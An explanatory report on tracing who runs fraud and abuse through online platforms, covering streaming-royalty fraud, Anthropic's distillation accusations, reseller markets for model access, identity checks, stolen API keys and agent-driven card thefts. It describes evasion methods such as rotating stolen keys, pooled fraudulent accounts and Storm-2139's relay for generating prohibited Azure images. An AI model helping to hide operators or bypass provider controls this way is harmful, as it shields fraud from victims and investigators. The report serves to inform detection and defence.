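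Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that Smith was the first streaming fraudster convicted in the United States, though Denmark had already convicted one. Smith told the court he hoped to work in audio production to repay the money. The indictment mentions four co-conspirators, including the head of the AI music company, but does not name them.

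His lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artist or songwriter. That is nearly true for any one musician, because the loss of $8 million over seven years was spread across thousands or millions of people. Each lost very little, which is why none of them sued and the case depended on prosecutors.

### Deezer's figures

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published more data on AI music than its larger competitors. Its detection software looks for traces that widely used music generators leave in a recording. The table combines Deezer's announcements with figures repeated by WIPO and the law firm Venable (2026).

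| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | About 10% |
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | About 50,000 | 34% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | About 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days |

AI tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer pays nothing for plays it judges to be fake. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, but still pays for them when real people listen.

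The 85 percent is an upper figure from Deezer's own classification, and Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious. Deezer put fraud across its whole catalogue at 8 percent of streams in 2025. AI tracks had only about 0.5 percent of streams that November, so even if 85 percent of those were fake, at least nine in ten fake plays went to other music. Smith used AI songs, but most fraudsters seem not to.

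Deezer's refusal to pay for fake plays has not kept the uploads down either. They rose about ninefold in 21 months. Uploaders can ignore Deezer's policy because a distributor sends the same track to dozens of services at once, often for a flat yearly fee. The uploads would stop being worthwhile only if Spotify, Apple and YouTube refused payment as reliably as Deezer does.

### Money the platform has not yet paid

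An acquiring bank protects itself by holding back part of a risky seller's takings. Platforms get similar protection by delaying payment. AdSense pays for each month's advertising in the second half of the next month. The MLC pays royalties for each month's streams about 75 days after the month ends. If all of Smith's royalties had come on the MLC's schedule, at $110,000 a month, he would always have had roughly $275,000 to $385,000 unpaid.

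A platform can keep this money without a court order, whether the account holder lives in the US or abroad. The MLC found irregularities in Smith's figures and withheld his royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*.

Someone who wants the money then has to ask for it. In March and April 2023, Smith's representatives wrote to the MLC that he had not manipulated any plays and that he, a human, had written all the songs. The indictment quotes these letters as evidence of the fraud. An operator behind a rented account has a harder choice, because they must either explain who they are to claim the money or lose two or three months' income.

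The delay helps only if someone acts during it. In November 2021 American prosecutors charged Jose Teran and a partner with collecting YouTube royalties on a huge catalogue of songs they did not own. YouTube briefly kept paying. Twelve days after Teran received the summons, $285,344.43 in royalties reached a bank account he alone controlled, and he opened an account at another bank the same day. YouTube then stopped the payments.

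### Cutting off a farm without naming its owner

When a platform demonetises an account, it stops paying the account holder. The platform knows the holder's name but has no general duty to disclose it, and privacy law may forbid it from doing so. For example, a content farm might publish an invented story that a local dentist is under investigation. The dentist complains, and Google removes the advertising. The story may stay online, and the dentist still does not know whom to sue.

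The dentist has one advantage over Shambaugh, who could not tell which companies had served his attacker. A page that carries AdSense advertisements usually has the publisher's account number in its code. A researcher can search for other sites that use the same number, and so map part of a farm without Google's help. The number also identifies which company to subpoena and for which record. Because it does not name anyone, the dentist would still need to sue an unknown defendant and obtain that subpoena, with the costs and delays these involve.

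American copyright law offers a quicker way to identify a farm's owner. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a writer whose article a farm has copied can ask a court clerk to subpoena the company hosting the copy, without first suing anybody. If the farm's owner disputes a takedown, they must provide a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, and the platform passes them to the complainant. This makes the owner of a farm that copies articles easier to identify than the owner of one that invents stories about people, although the invented stories may do far more harm. Both procedures can still produce only a false name or a rented account, and dishonest claimants have used copyright complaints to obtain critics' addresses.

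Most victims of streaming fraud would gain little from learning the fraudster's name. A songwriter who lost forty dollars to Smith would not have sued him. The platform could help by recalculating the month's royalties and paying the difference, without telling the songwriter anything about Smith.

### Creators who lose their pay by mistake

When a platform withheld his money in 2019, Smith complained that it had "provided me no chance to defend myself". He was lying about the plays, but an innocent musician might have made the same complaint.

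The BBC reported on Final Thirteen, a Welsh rock band whose music disappeared from streaming services after one track suddenly gained tens of thousands of plays. The band had assumed that airplay on Radio 1 explained the jump. Musicians can receive fake plays they never bought. Some fraudsters have bots play genuine songs to disguise their fraud, and others sell places on playlists that turn out to have no human listeners. Spotify charges distributors for tracks with flagrantly artificial plays, and some distributors pass the charge on to the musician. A distributor that earns a few dollars a year from a customer has little reason to spend an hour investigating.

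Website owners have had similar trouble with AdSense. Free Range Content, a small American company, noticed a suspicious jump in its advertising earnings in early 2014 and contacted Google about it. Google closed the account within days and withheld the money. The company sued on behalf of itself and other publishers, alleging that Google often closed accounts shortly before a payment was due. Google denied wrongdoing and settled in 2018 for $11 million. Paying late gives a platform leverage over account holders, but it also tempts the platform to withhold money unfairly, at least where it keeps what it withholds. Returning the money to advertisers, or to the royalty pool, would remove most of that temptation.

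Platforms sometimes ban the wrong people when they try to catch returning operators. In November 2025 YouTube terminated the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers, because it had linked him to a Japanese channel it had closed for copyright violations. He denied any connection to that channel, and YouTube restored his own after other creators publicised the case, which a creator with 2,000 subscribers could not expect them to do.

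A YouTube creator who loses advertising income over inauthentic content has 21 days to appeal, and may send a video of up to five minutes showing how they make their work. If the appeal fails, they can usually reapply 90 days after losing the income. Such a video was once good evidence of human effort, but a content farm can now make one with AI. Meta takes appeals through the creator's account dashboard. Musicians often have to appeal through their distributor because they have no contract with the streaming service.

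The EU's Digital Services Act normally requires a platform that suspends someone's payments to give reasons. Larger platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide them by software alone. A creator can then go to an independent dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

It is hard to estimate how often platforms are wrong, because most people never appeal, but YouTube's copyright system gives some idea. In the first half of 2021 it made more than 722 million claims, many of which diverted a video's advertising income to the claimant. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of the claims but won about 60 percent of those disputes, or some 2.2 million mistaken claims. If an uploader objects promptly, YouTube holds the disputed video's income and pays it to whoever wins. A streaming service could do the same with suspicious royalties,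 keeping the money from a fraudster during the investigation and paying an honest musician in full a few months late.

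## Fraudulent Claude accounts and the resale of model access

Unlike a streaming platform, which pays its account holders, a model provider collects money from them. Its billing records can still show that accounts in different names belong to one customer. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described an investigation of this kind into about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent.

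Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had used the accounts to copy Claude's abilities. No agent had cheated or attacked a stranger, but the operator of a harmful agent could rent access through the same sort of accounts. The case is therefore a fair test of how well a provider can identify a customer who is hiding their identity.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

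Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors doing it in breach of its terms, and argues that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as an allegation and asked where standard industry practice begins.

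| Company | Exchanges | Abilities allegedly copied | Clues Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, matching patterns and timing, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision | Request metadata |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing |

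Anthropic mentioned shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, which accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Payments may have helped in the other two investigations, but Anthropic has published nothing showing that they did.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a coding agent can get through in a few days. Individual prompts also looked harmless. Anthropic's example, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The total of 24,000 fraudulent accounts was also small compared with the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic (2026) reports banning in the second half of 2025.

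### Linking accounts that look separate

A provider that suspects a group of accounts can look for anything they have in common.

| Clue | What it may show | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One customer pays for several accounts | An employer's card covers its staff |
| Timing | One program divides its work among accounts | Unrelated customers schedule jobs on the hour |
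| Network address | Requests leave through one connection | A university or a privacy service shares the address |
| Request metadata | The same software or person sent the requests | Thousands of customers use that software |

A provider can tell when accounts use the same payment card without storing card numbers, because payment companies commonly supply a code that stays the same each time a customer enters that card. A match shows whose card was used, but not who wrote the prompts. A customer can also avoid a match by buying a new prepaid card for each account, as the researchers who ordered from spam pharmacies did for each order.

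Timing can help link accounts because a program that spreads work over many of them tends to produce a regular pattern of activity. If account A reaches its hourly limit and account B takes up the same task seconds later, and this happens every hour for a week, the two probably share a controller. Anthropic saw synchronized traffic across the DeepSeek accounts and interpreted it as load balancing, which increases throughput and makes each account less conspicuous. A network address is weaker evidence, since thousands of unrelated people may share one and a single customer may use hundreds.

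Request metadata is information sent with a prompt, such as the name and version of the program that sent it. Some programs also attach a label for the individual user. That label can lead to a person, while the other clues only group accounts together, but whoever controls the program can usually change what it sends.

One match between two accounts proves little at a large provider. Suppose the provider has a million accounts, and any two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some clue. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500,000 pairs would match by chance. If a second clue is just as rare and independent of the first, the expected number of chance matches on both falls to about one half.

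Real clues are rarely independent. Colleagues in one office share a network address, a company card and working hours, so these three clues together may show only that they have the same employer. A business that resells access creates the same problem on a larger scale, because it may pay for all its customers' accounts and send all their requests through its own servers.

### How strong the attribution is

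Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the metadata or name the people. If an employee's user name appeared in the data for hundreds of accounts, for example, that would be hard to explain innocently, although somebody could have planted the name.

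In the MiniMax case, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The quick switch adds little evidence, since a reseller's ordinary customers would also hurry to try a new model.

Anthropic made the attribution itself, and no court or outside investigator has publicly tested it. Anthropic competes with all three companies and used the announcement to argue for American controls on chip exports, but it also had logs that outsiders lacked. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

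The investigation therefore identified three companies and some individuals, whose names Anthropic did not publish, but it led to no judgment. The cut-off was temporary at best because, according to Anthropic, a new account replaced each one it banned.

It is also unclear how many of the 24,000 accounts the three companies controlled. Anthropic says the companies bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with unrelated requests from other customers. If the 24,000 include those accounts, that reseller ran most of them.

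### Who buys and sells access

In the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described resellers that Chinese developers call transfer stations. A transfer station passes its customers' requests to a model provider through accounts held in other names. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and do not need a foreign bank card or a connection that appears to come from abroad.

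Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo about Chinese copying in April, misread this market as something a few AI laboratories designed. She says its customers include students, professors, hobbyists, technology workers, and companies that build the access into their own products. Many just want a better model or a lower price.

Few participants run the whole business. Some merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and others supply phone numbers or payment cards. A reseller pools the accounts and replaces any that the provider closes. Smaller sellers buy access wholesale and offer it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Closing one reseller leaves its suppliers and customers in place. Qian estimates that a replacement can be ready within hours, whereas the spam pharmacies needed weeks to replace a bank.

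Matt Lenhard investigated the market in 2026 and found price-comparison sites, affiliate programmes and a daily lottery for API keys. The ten busiest resellers he tracks together receive 3.6 million visits a month, according to the extracts posted by skybrian in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. This figure counts visits rather than customers, so a programmer who checks prices every morning would add about thirty. Willison (2026) notes in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* that the software that runs the pools is mostly free and has legitimate uses.

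The English-language side of the market looks smaller. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login software company Okta, examines Poison Claude, a service that accidentally revealed it had 881 users. It charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price, payable in crypto. Okta reported the service to Anthropic and to Cloudflare, which was shielding the service's website. Cloudflare put a warning in front of one Poison Claude web address but declined to act against another.

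### How resellers undercut the provider

According to Qian, a typical price in China is 1 yuan for a dollar's worth of model use, a discount of about 86 percent at 7 yuan to the dollar. Lenhard found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He describes this as roughly $0.13 of use for each dollar spent, but 0.13 seems to be the price in yuan of a dollar's worth of credit, or about two cents.

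Resellers save money partly by collecting free trial credit, misusing discounts for students and companies, or splitting one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Poison Claude told its customers that it relied on bonus credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new users of its cloud service. At Poison Claude's prices, that credit would sell for $5 to $15, so the business needs a steady supply of new accounts.

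Other methods are plainly fraudulent. Lenhard describes resellers who pay by card and later dispute the charge, use stolen cards, or route requests through another company's customer-support chatbot. Resellers can also supply a pool with keys taken from paying customers. Qian could not establish how much of the trade depends on stolen cards.

A reseller can read and keep everything that passes through its server, and it may also make money by selling what it keeps. Records of a strong model solving real programming problems are useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that selling these records was the real source of profit. She found collections of Claude's answers circulating online without a clear origin, but could not verify that resellers systematically sell their records. If they do, a company could buy Claude's answers for distillation without opening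 a Claude account.

### Whose name is on the bill

Suppose the operator of the fake phone shop buys model access from a small seller on Taobao. That seller buys from a larger reseller, whose pool of accounts includes one opened with a stranger's identity. When a customer of the phone shop complains, an investigator persuades the model provider to search its logs and finds the requests in which the agent wrote the shop's pages.

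| Record holder | What the record would probably show |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The stranger's name, the reseller's payment method and the reseller's network address |
| Large reseller | The requests, and the small seller as its customer |
| Small seller | The operator's order and perhaps a chat name |
| Alipay or WeChat | The verified identities of the operator and the small seller |

The provider's record correctly shows which account was used but is misleading about who operated the agent. Access through a cloud company such as Amazon adds another step to tracing the operator, because the cloud company holds the billing record. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker for the provider to find, but this would lead to the same pooled account.

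When a reseller actually forwards requests to the American provider, the provider still runs the model, can read the requests that reach it and can refuse dangerous ones. Qian therefore goes too far in writing that the reseller, rather than the provider, controls inference (the running of the model) for these users. But the provider can no longer tell which requests come from the same person, so it may not notice someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

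The payment trail continues past the reseller. Chinese rules require payment apps to verify their users' identities, so Alipay may have better identity records for the phone shop's operator than Anthropic has for many of its direct customers. An American victim would need help from Chinese authorities to see those records, while a Chinese investigator could get them much more directly. If the operator paid Poison Claude in crypto, no payment app would have the operator's name, though a crypto exchange might.

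### Tests of what resellers deliver

Two studies checked whether customers receive the model they pay for. The answer also matters to investigators, who might ask the wrong provider for logs if they don't know which model was served.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the published code behind papers from two AI conferences. They found 92 projects that called commercial language models, and 21 of those projects used at least one unofficial reseller. They traced the resellers' web addresses to other projects and identified 17 resellers used in 187 papers. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity, and customers commonly paid into a personal Alipay or WeChat account. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

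The researchers then tested three popular resellers, each offering eight models. They asked each of the 24 offerings the same set of questions and used software to find the known model whose answers were most similar. In 11 cases the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Two of the resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of a small, free Chinese model. On models whose identity the researchers already knew, the method was right 96 percent of the time.

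In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, not a cheap substitute. The largest drop in quality came from offerings that passed the identity test. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly when accessed through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Qian cites this as evidence of swapped models, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the right model and limited how much reasoning it could do.

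Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose 25 questions per model that the genuine model could usually answer and cheaper models often got wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price differed measurably in accuracy from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A difference at least that large would arise about 7 percent of the time if price had no effect, so the evidence is suggestive. The least accurate cut-price version of Claude Opus 5 answered 41 percent correctly, compared with 100 percent for the official version.

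The sample probably leaves out some of the riskiest sellers, because Wu and colleagues included only those that had an English website and took payment by card or PayPal. Their test could also miss a partial swap. When they simulated a reseller that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the swap only 4 percent of the time.

The researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions. But responses from four resellers included requests to use a software tool after the researchers had turned tools off, which could matter for an agent that acts on such requests automatically. Some resellers also reported implausible token counts. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, three resellers reported about 4,400, of which exactly 4,224 were marked as stored from earlier requests.

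Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the resellers had added hidden instructions or altered the count. If they added hidden instructions, the matching figures may mean that the three resellers share software or a supplier. A provider could then search its logs for the same block of text and group the accounts that sent it, even if each account used a different payment card.

A substitution can completely break an investigator's trail. The phone shop's operator may sincerely say that the agent runs on Claude, but Anthropic may find no trace of it because the reseller sent the requests to another company's model or ran a free one itself.

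### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike banks, model providers set their own identity rules. Governments have put more effort into rules for companies that rent out computing power than into rules for model providers. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries. In April 2026, it began requiring some users to prove their identity, in addition to the phone number and payment card with a matching billing address that it already asked for.

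According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie, which Persona, an outside company, compares with the document.

When Anthropic updated its privacy policy that summer, its spokesperson Michael Aciman described a narrower purpose for the document checks. He said they applied to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A user can't be sure from the two descriptions when to expect a check. Qian wrote that she could still use Claude from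 mainland China without facing one.

Reports that API customers are exempt remain unconfirmed. Anthropic's help page neither exempts them nor lists the types of account it covers. An exemption would leave a large gap, since the resellers in the February case sent their traffic through the API and cloud companies. Anthropic said then that it had tightened verification for the education, security research and startup accounts that fraudsters most often exploited, but did not explain how.

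In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring API customers to verify their organisation before using some of its most advanced models. Someone had to present a government identity document from a supported country on the organisation's behalf. Each document could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year, so a reseller that wanted 20,000 verified organisations within a year would have needed about 5,000 people's documents. The check established only who one representative was, whereas a bank also has to ask who owns the company.

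Identity checks can make some kinds of resale unprofitable. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for strangers, and that iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for Worldcoin, a crypto project, sold for under $30. If a verified identity cost a reseller $20, a $100 credit that sells for $5 to $15 would no longer be worth collecting, but a subscription shared among many customers might still be profitable.

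Resellers still had accounts in July 2026, when Okta was studying Poison Claude's prices. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's checks in particular, because Poison Claude used at least some Amazon accounts.

The checks make it harder for an operator to hide, but they do less to identify one. A court that demands the record of a verified account may receive the genuine passport of someone who sold the use of their face for a few dollars. That person may then have to explain a fraud they know nothing about. Qian warns that criminals can reuse the same images to open bank accounts.

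### What users give up

Honest users submit the same documents. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on them and uses them only to confirm identity and meet its obligations. But the same help page says Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The privacy policy also covers a template of the user's facial geometry, the measurements software uses to recognize a face.

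Outsourcing keeps the images off the model provider's own systems, but they can still leak, and users can't change their face or date of birth as they could a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside customer-service firm. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal against a decision about their age.

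An identity check also excludes people who lack the right documents. Anthropic accepts only physical documents with a photograph, and rejects temporary paper identity cards and digital driving licences. A refugee waiting for a permanent card might have no acceptable document, while a fraudster with money can pay someone who has one to pass the check.

Some people with valid passports report losing access as well. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living legally in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The user submitted a Russian passport two days after paying for a subscription, and the account was suspended immediately. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

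Nobody has shown that nationality caused the suspensions. Anthropic's published rules do not bar Russian citizens, and they list other possible reasons for a ban after verification, such as opening the account from an unsupported country. One user in Georgia shared an unauthenticated message citing "a large number of signals" that broke the usage policy. Users cannot easily rebut signals that the company does not describe. Anthropic offers an appeal form, but a clear reason for the ban would help an innocent customer more than another passport check.

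The burdens of document checks are easier to justify for an account that spends thousands of dollars a month or runs hundreds of agents than for a student who wants help with an essay. A provider could reserve these checks for heavy use and make bulk registration harder in other ways. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and says it has not seen them in any fraudulent sign-up campaign it tracks. Okta sells products that support passkeys, which is a reason to give its recommendation somewhat less weight. Passkeys also would not give a court the account holder's name, but they would let a provider slow the supply of false accounts without collecting passports.

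Lenhard expects stricter checks to move the abuse elsewhere, particularly to companies that build applications on these models. A reseller that cannot open its own account can send requests through one of these companies' chatbots. The provider will then bill a real, correctly identified business that does not know who is using its access.

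## Stolen API keys and bills that name the victim

A reseller has to open or buy the accounts it uses, but an operator with a stolen API key doesn't need an account, because the provider bills the agent's work to the customer whose key was stolen. That customer's name, card and address are genuine, so the billing record is accurate and leads to the victim.

A key for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Anyone who has the key can use it, because the provider charges each request to the key's account, as Hou, Wang and colleagues explain in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026).

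Many keys leak because programmers write them into code and forget to remove them before publishing it. Thieves use software to search public code for keys, and they also steal keys in data breaches. If the operator of the fake phone shop used a key that a bakery had left in its website's code, a provider that searched its logs for the shop would find the bakery.

### Patriot Bait

*One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes a Russian speaker who had 73 keys for Google's Gemini models, probably all stolen. He ran a Telegram channel while posing as an American patriot. The channel opened in February 2021 and had about 17,000 subscribers when Trend Micro investigated it in 2026. For years he mostly forwarded other people's posts and links to news stories, but from September 2025 he increasingly used AI to produce the content. Trend Micro calls the campaign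 Patriot Bait and thinks he wanted money more than political influence. He called his subscribers "mammoths", Russian slang for easy victims.

In one session of about 16 hours, Gemini moved the operator's control server, fixed code and helped set up an automated system for writing posts. The operator also pasted in 40 of the keys. Gemini tested each one and wrote a program that used them in turn, with a one-hour rest period. When he woke the next day, he found that the system had posted every 20 minutes all night. The posts were supposed to look American but contained Russian slang.

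Using the keys in turn also divides the cost among their owners. If the month's work cost $365, an even split across 73 accounts would add $5 to each bill, which few businesses would notice.

The operation achieved little for its size. The operator cracked 29 WordPress administrator accounts, breached at least one company and emptied at least one victim's crypto wallet. He also promoted a crypto token, but public transaction records showed no meaningful returns. Because the stolen keys kept his running costs near zero, he could continue without earning much.

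Trend Micro found him because he had left his server's contents exposed. Even with his files, scripts and conversations with Gemini, the company identifies him only by his Telegram handle, bandcampro.

Besides the stolen keys, he used a virtual machine in the Netherlands and bought stolen login data. When a stolen credential failed during the long session, he switched to his own Google Cloud project. If he gave Google a payment card for that project, an investigator could learn more from its billing record than from the other 73 combined. Trend Micro does not report that anyone followed up on that record.

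### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to the complaint, a group had written a program for ordering images and a relay that attached stolen keys to the requests. Members sold access to others, who made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

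Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In December 2024, it sued ten unnamed people as John Does in a federal court in Virginia. Shambaugh could have filed a John Doe suit too, but Microsoft had its own server logs, a legal department and losses to claim for. It argued that the court had authority over defendants abroad partly because they had used an Amazon server in Virginia and web addresses ending in .org and .net, which companies based in the state administer.

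The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the reaction when the filings became public in January. On a discussion board, people speculated about who the defendants were. One wrote that a developer known as Fiz had leaked a real first name on two programming sites, and another post linked to a matching LinkedIn profile. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, including one known as Drago. Some people in the group's channels published the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs.

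On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers and sellers, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. CyberScoop reports that the company had previously known the defendants only by the websites and tools they used. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police in the United States and abroad.

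Payments seem to have played little part in finding these names. In its complaint, Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" and cites no payment record as a source. Discovery, the legal process for obtaining evidence, could have included a payment company's files, but the clues Microsoft published are a leaked name and tips from people trying to shift the blame. Microsoft mentions payments mainly to describe harm, alleging that the defendants meant to drain the balances of paying customers and avoid buying model access themselves. The group's own customers presumably paid the sellers, and those payments might also have led to names.

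Before going to court, Microsoft stopped the misuse of the stolen keys by cancelling and replacing them, apparently by September 2024. It alleges that other parts of the scheme continued until at least January 2025. It asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its access controls, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

The suit has apparently not led to a judgment. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records the seizure order but no ruling on liability. Even if Microsoft wins, it will struggle to collect damages from a defendant in Iran.

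### Card thieves who paid for their models

Some operators run up bills of their own. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator whose agents attacked hundreds of online shops and took the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two companies. Gambit, the security firm where Sela works, recovered a server the operator used. The server's contents showed that the operator had an account at OpenRouter, which provides many firms' models through a single account.

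The account had spent $7,005.71 over four weeks by 25 August 2026. The agents then ran for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume, and Sela estimates the full cost at $12,000 to $18,000. Doubling the weekly rate for those three weeks gives a total of about $17,500, so the lower estimate depends on the later work having used cheaper models.

The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of a scan, from the operator's own review of 101 completed scans. Costs ranged from $3.13 to $79.31. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies, roughly one for every four attempts. At $25 an attempt, each compromised company would have cost the operator about $100, which is very little for a database of payment cards.

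The case is better evidence about costs than about the operator's identity. OpenRouter's billing record could lead to the operator, unless they had stolen that account too or opened it under a false name. Sela reports short instructions typed in Chinese, which do little to narrow the search. Gambit and its partners took steps to shut down the operator's servers, but InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), citing Cloudflare, reports that the attacker kept setting up new ones.

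A similar theft in November ran up an even smaller bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* that the security firm SOCRadar found the stolen cards on another exposed server. An OpenRouter account had paid $75.77 for 24 of the agent's runs, too little to stand out among ordinary customers' bills. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that SOCRadar has not linked the operator to a known group or seen the cards offered for sale. Both operators used Strix and Cairn, but anyone can download these hacking programs, so the shared tools are weak evidence that one person was behind both thefts.

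### What a victim's bill can show

Victims often learn about a stolen key from the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a software business whose monthly spending on Gemini rose from about $180 to more than $82,000. The other two customers in the table had not had a key stolen in the usual sense. One had put a key on a public website for a different purpose. The other, named Davies, had published an app at an unlisted web address, and Tom's Hardware reports that Google's system attached the key to every request a stranger sent there.

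| Customer | Usual spending or budget | Unauthorised charges |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers in Mexico | $180 a month | $82,314 in two days |
| Family tire shop in Brazil | About $44 a month | $7,500 in an hour, and $6,500 pending |
| Davies | Budget of $7 | About $18,000 overnight |

From jumps of this size, the customer can tell that something is wrong and roughly when it began, and can then find out which key was used. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a member of the Brazilian family traces 593,546 of about 594,000 requests to one key. This rules out the family's other keys as the source of the jump, but it does not identify who sent the requests.

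To trace whoever used a stolen key, an investigator needs the network addresses in the provider's logs. An address may lead to a rented server, and the server company has its own billing record. In Microsoft's case, the images passed through an Amazon server, so Amazon would have had an account for whoever rented it. An address can also link victims. Each owner of the 73 Gemini keys could have seen at most a little unexplained use, while Google could have checked whether keys from dozens of unrelated customers were being used from one address. Some honest services also use many customers' keys from one address, because they let customers supply their own, but calling two or three of the owners would show whether the keys had been stolen.

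Microsoft states in its complaint that its Azure service for OpenAI's models keeps prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. A customer who first notices the theft on a monthly bill may therefore find that the earliest of these records have already been deleted. Anyone who suspects theft should cancel the key and, at the same time, ask the provider to preserve its logs.

Small thefts are hard to spot on a bill. A company that spends $50,000 a month on models is unlikely to question another $300, although that would have paid for about 95 of the November card thief's runs. It would be more likely to notice if it gave each of its programs a separate key, because a key for a program that works only on weekdays should show no use on a Sunday.

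### Spending limits and expiry dates

A budget alert notifies a customer of spending, while a hard limit is supposed to stop it. Davies had a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap, but neither prevented the $18,000 bill. Google had already charged A$10,000 to Davies's card by the time the alert arrived the next morning.

One likely reason is that usage takes time to reach the billing system. The Mexican developers' charges averaged about $1,700 an hour. If the billing data were six hours old, a $500 limit would let through more than $10,000 before it took effect. A limit on requests per minute works faster because the provider can count requests as they arrive. Prepaid credit also caps the customer's loss if the provider refuses to let the balance go below zero. Both can cut off a legitimate customer on its busiest day, so customers need a quick way to raise the limit or add credit, preferably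 one that a thief with only the key cannot use.

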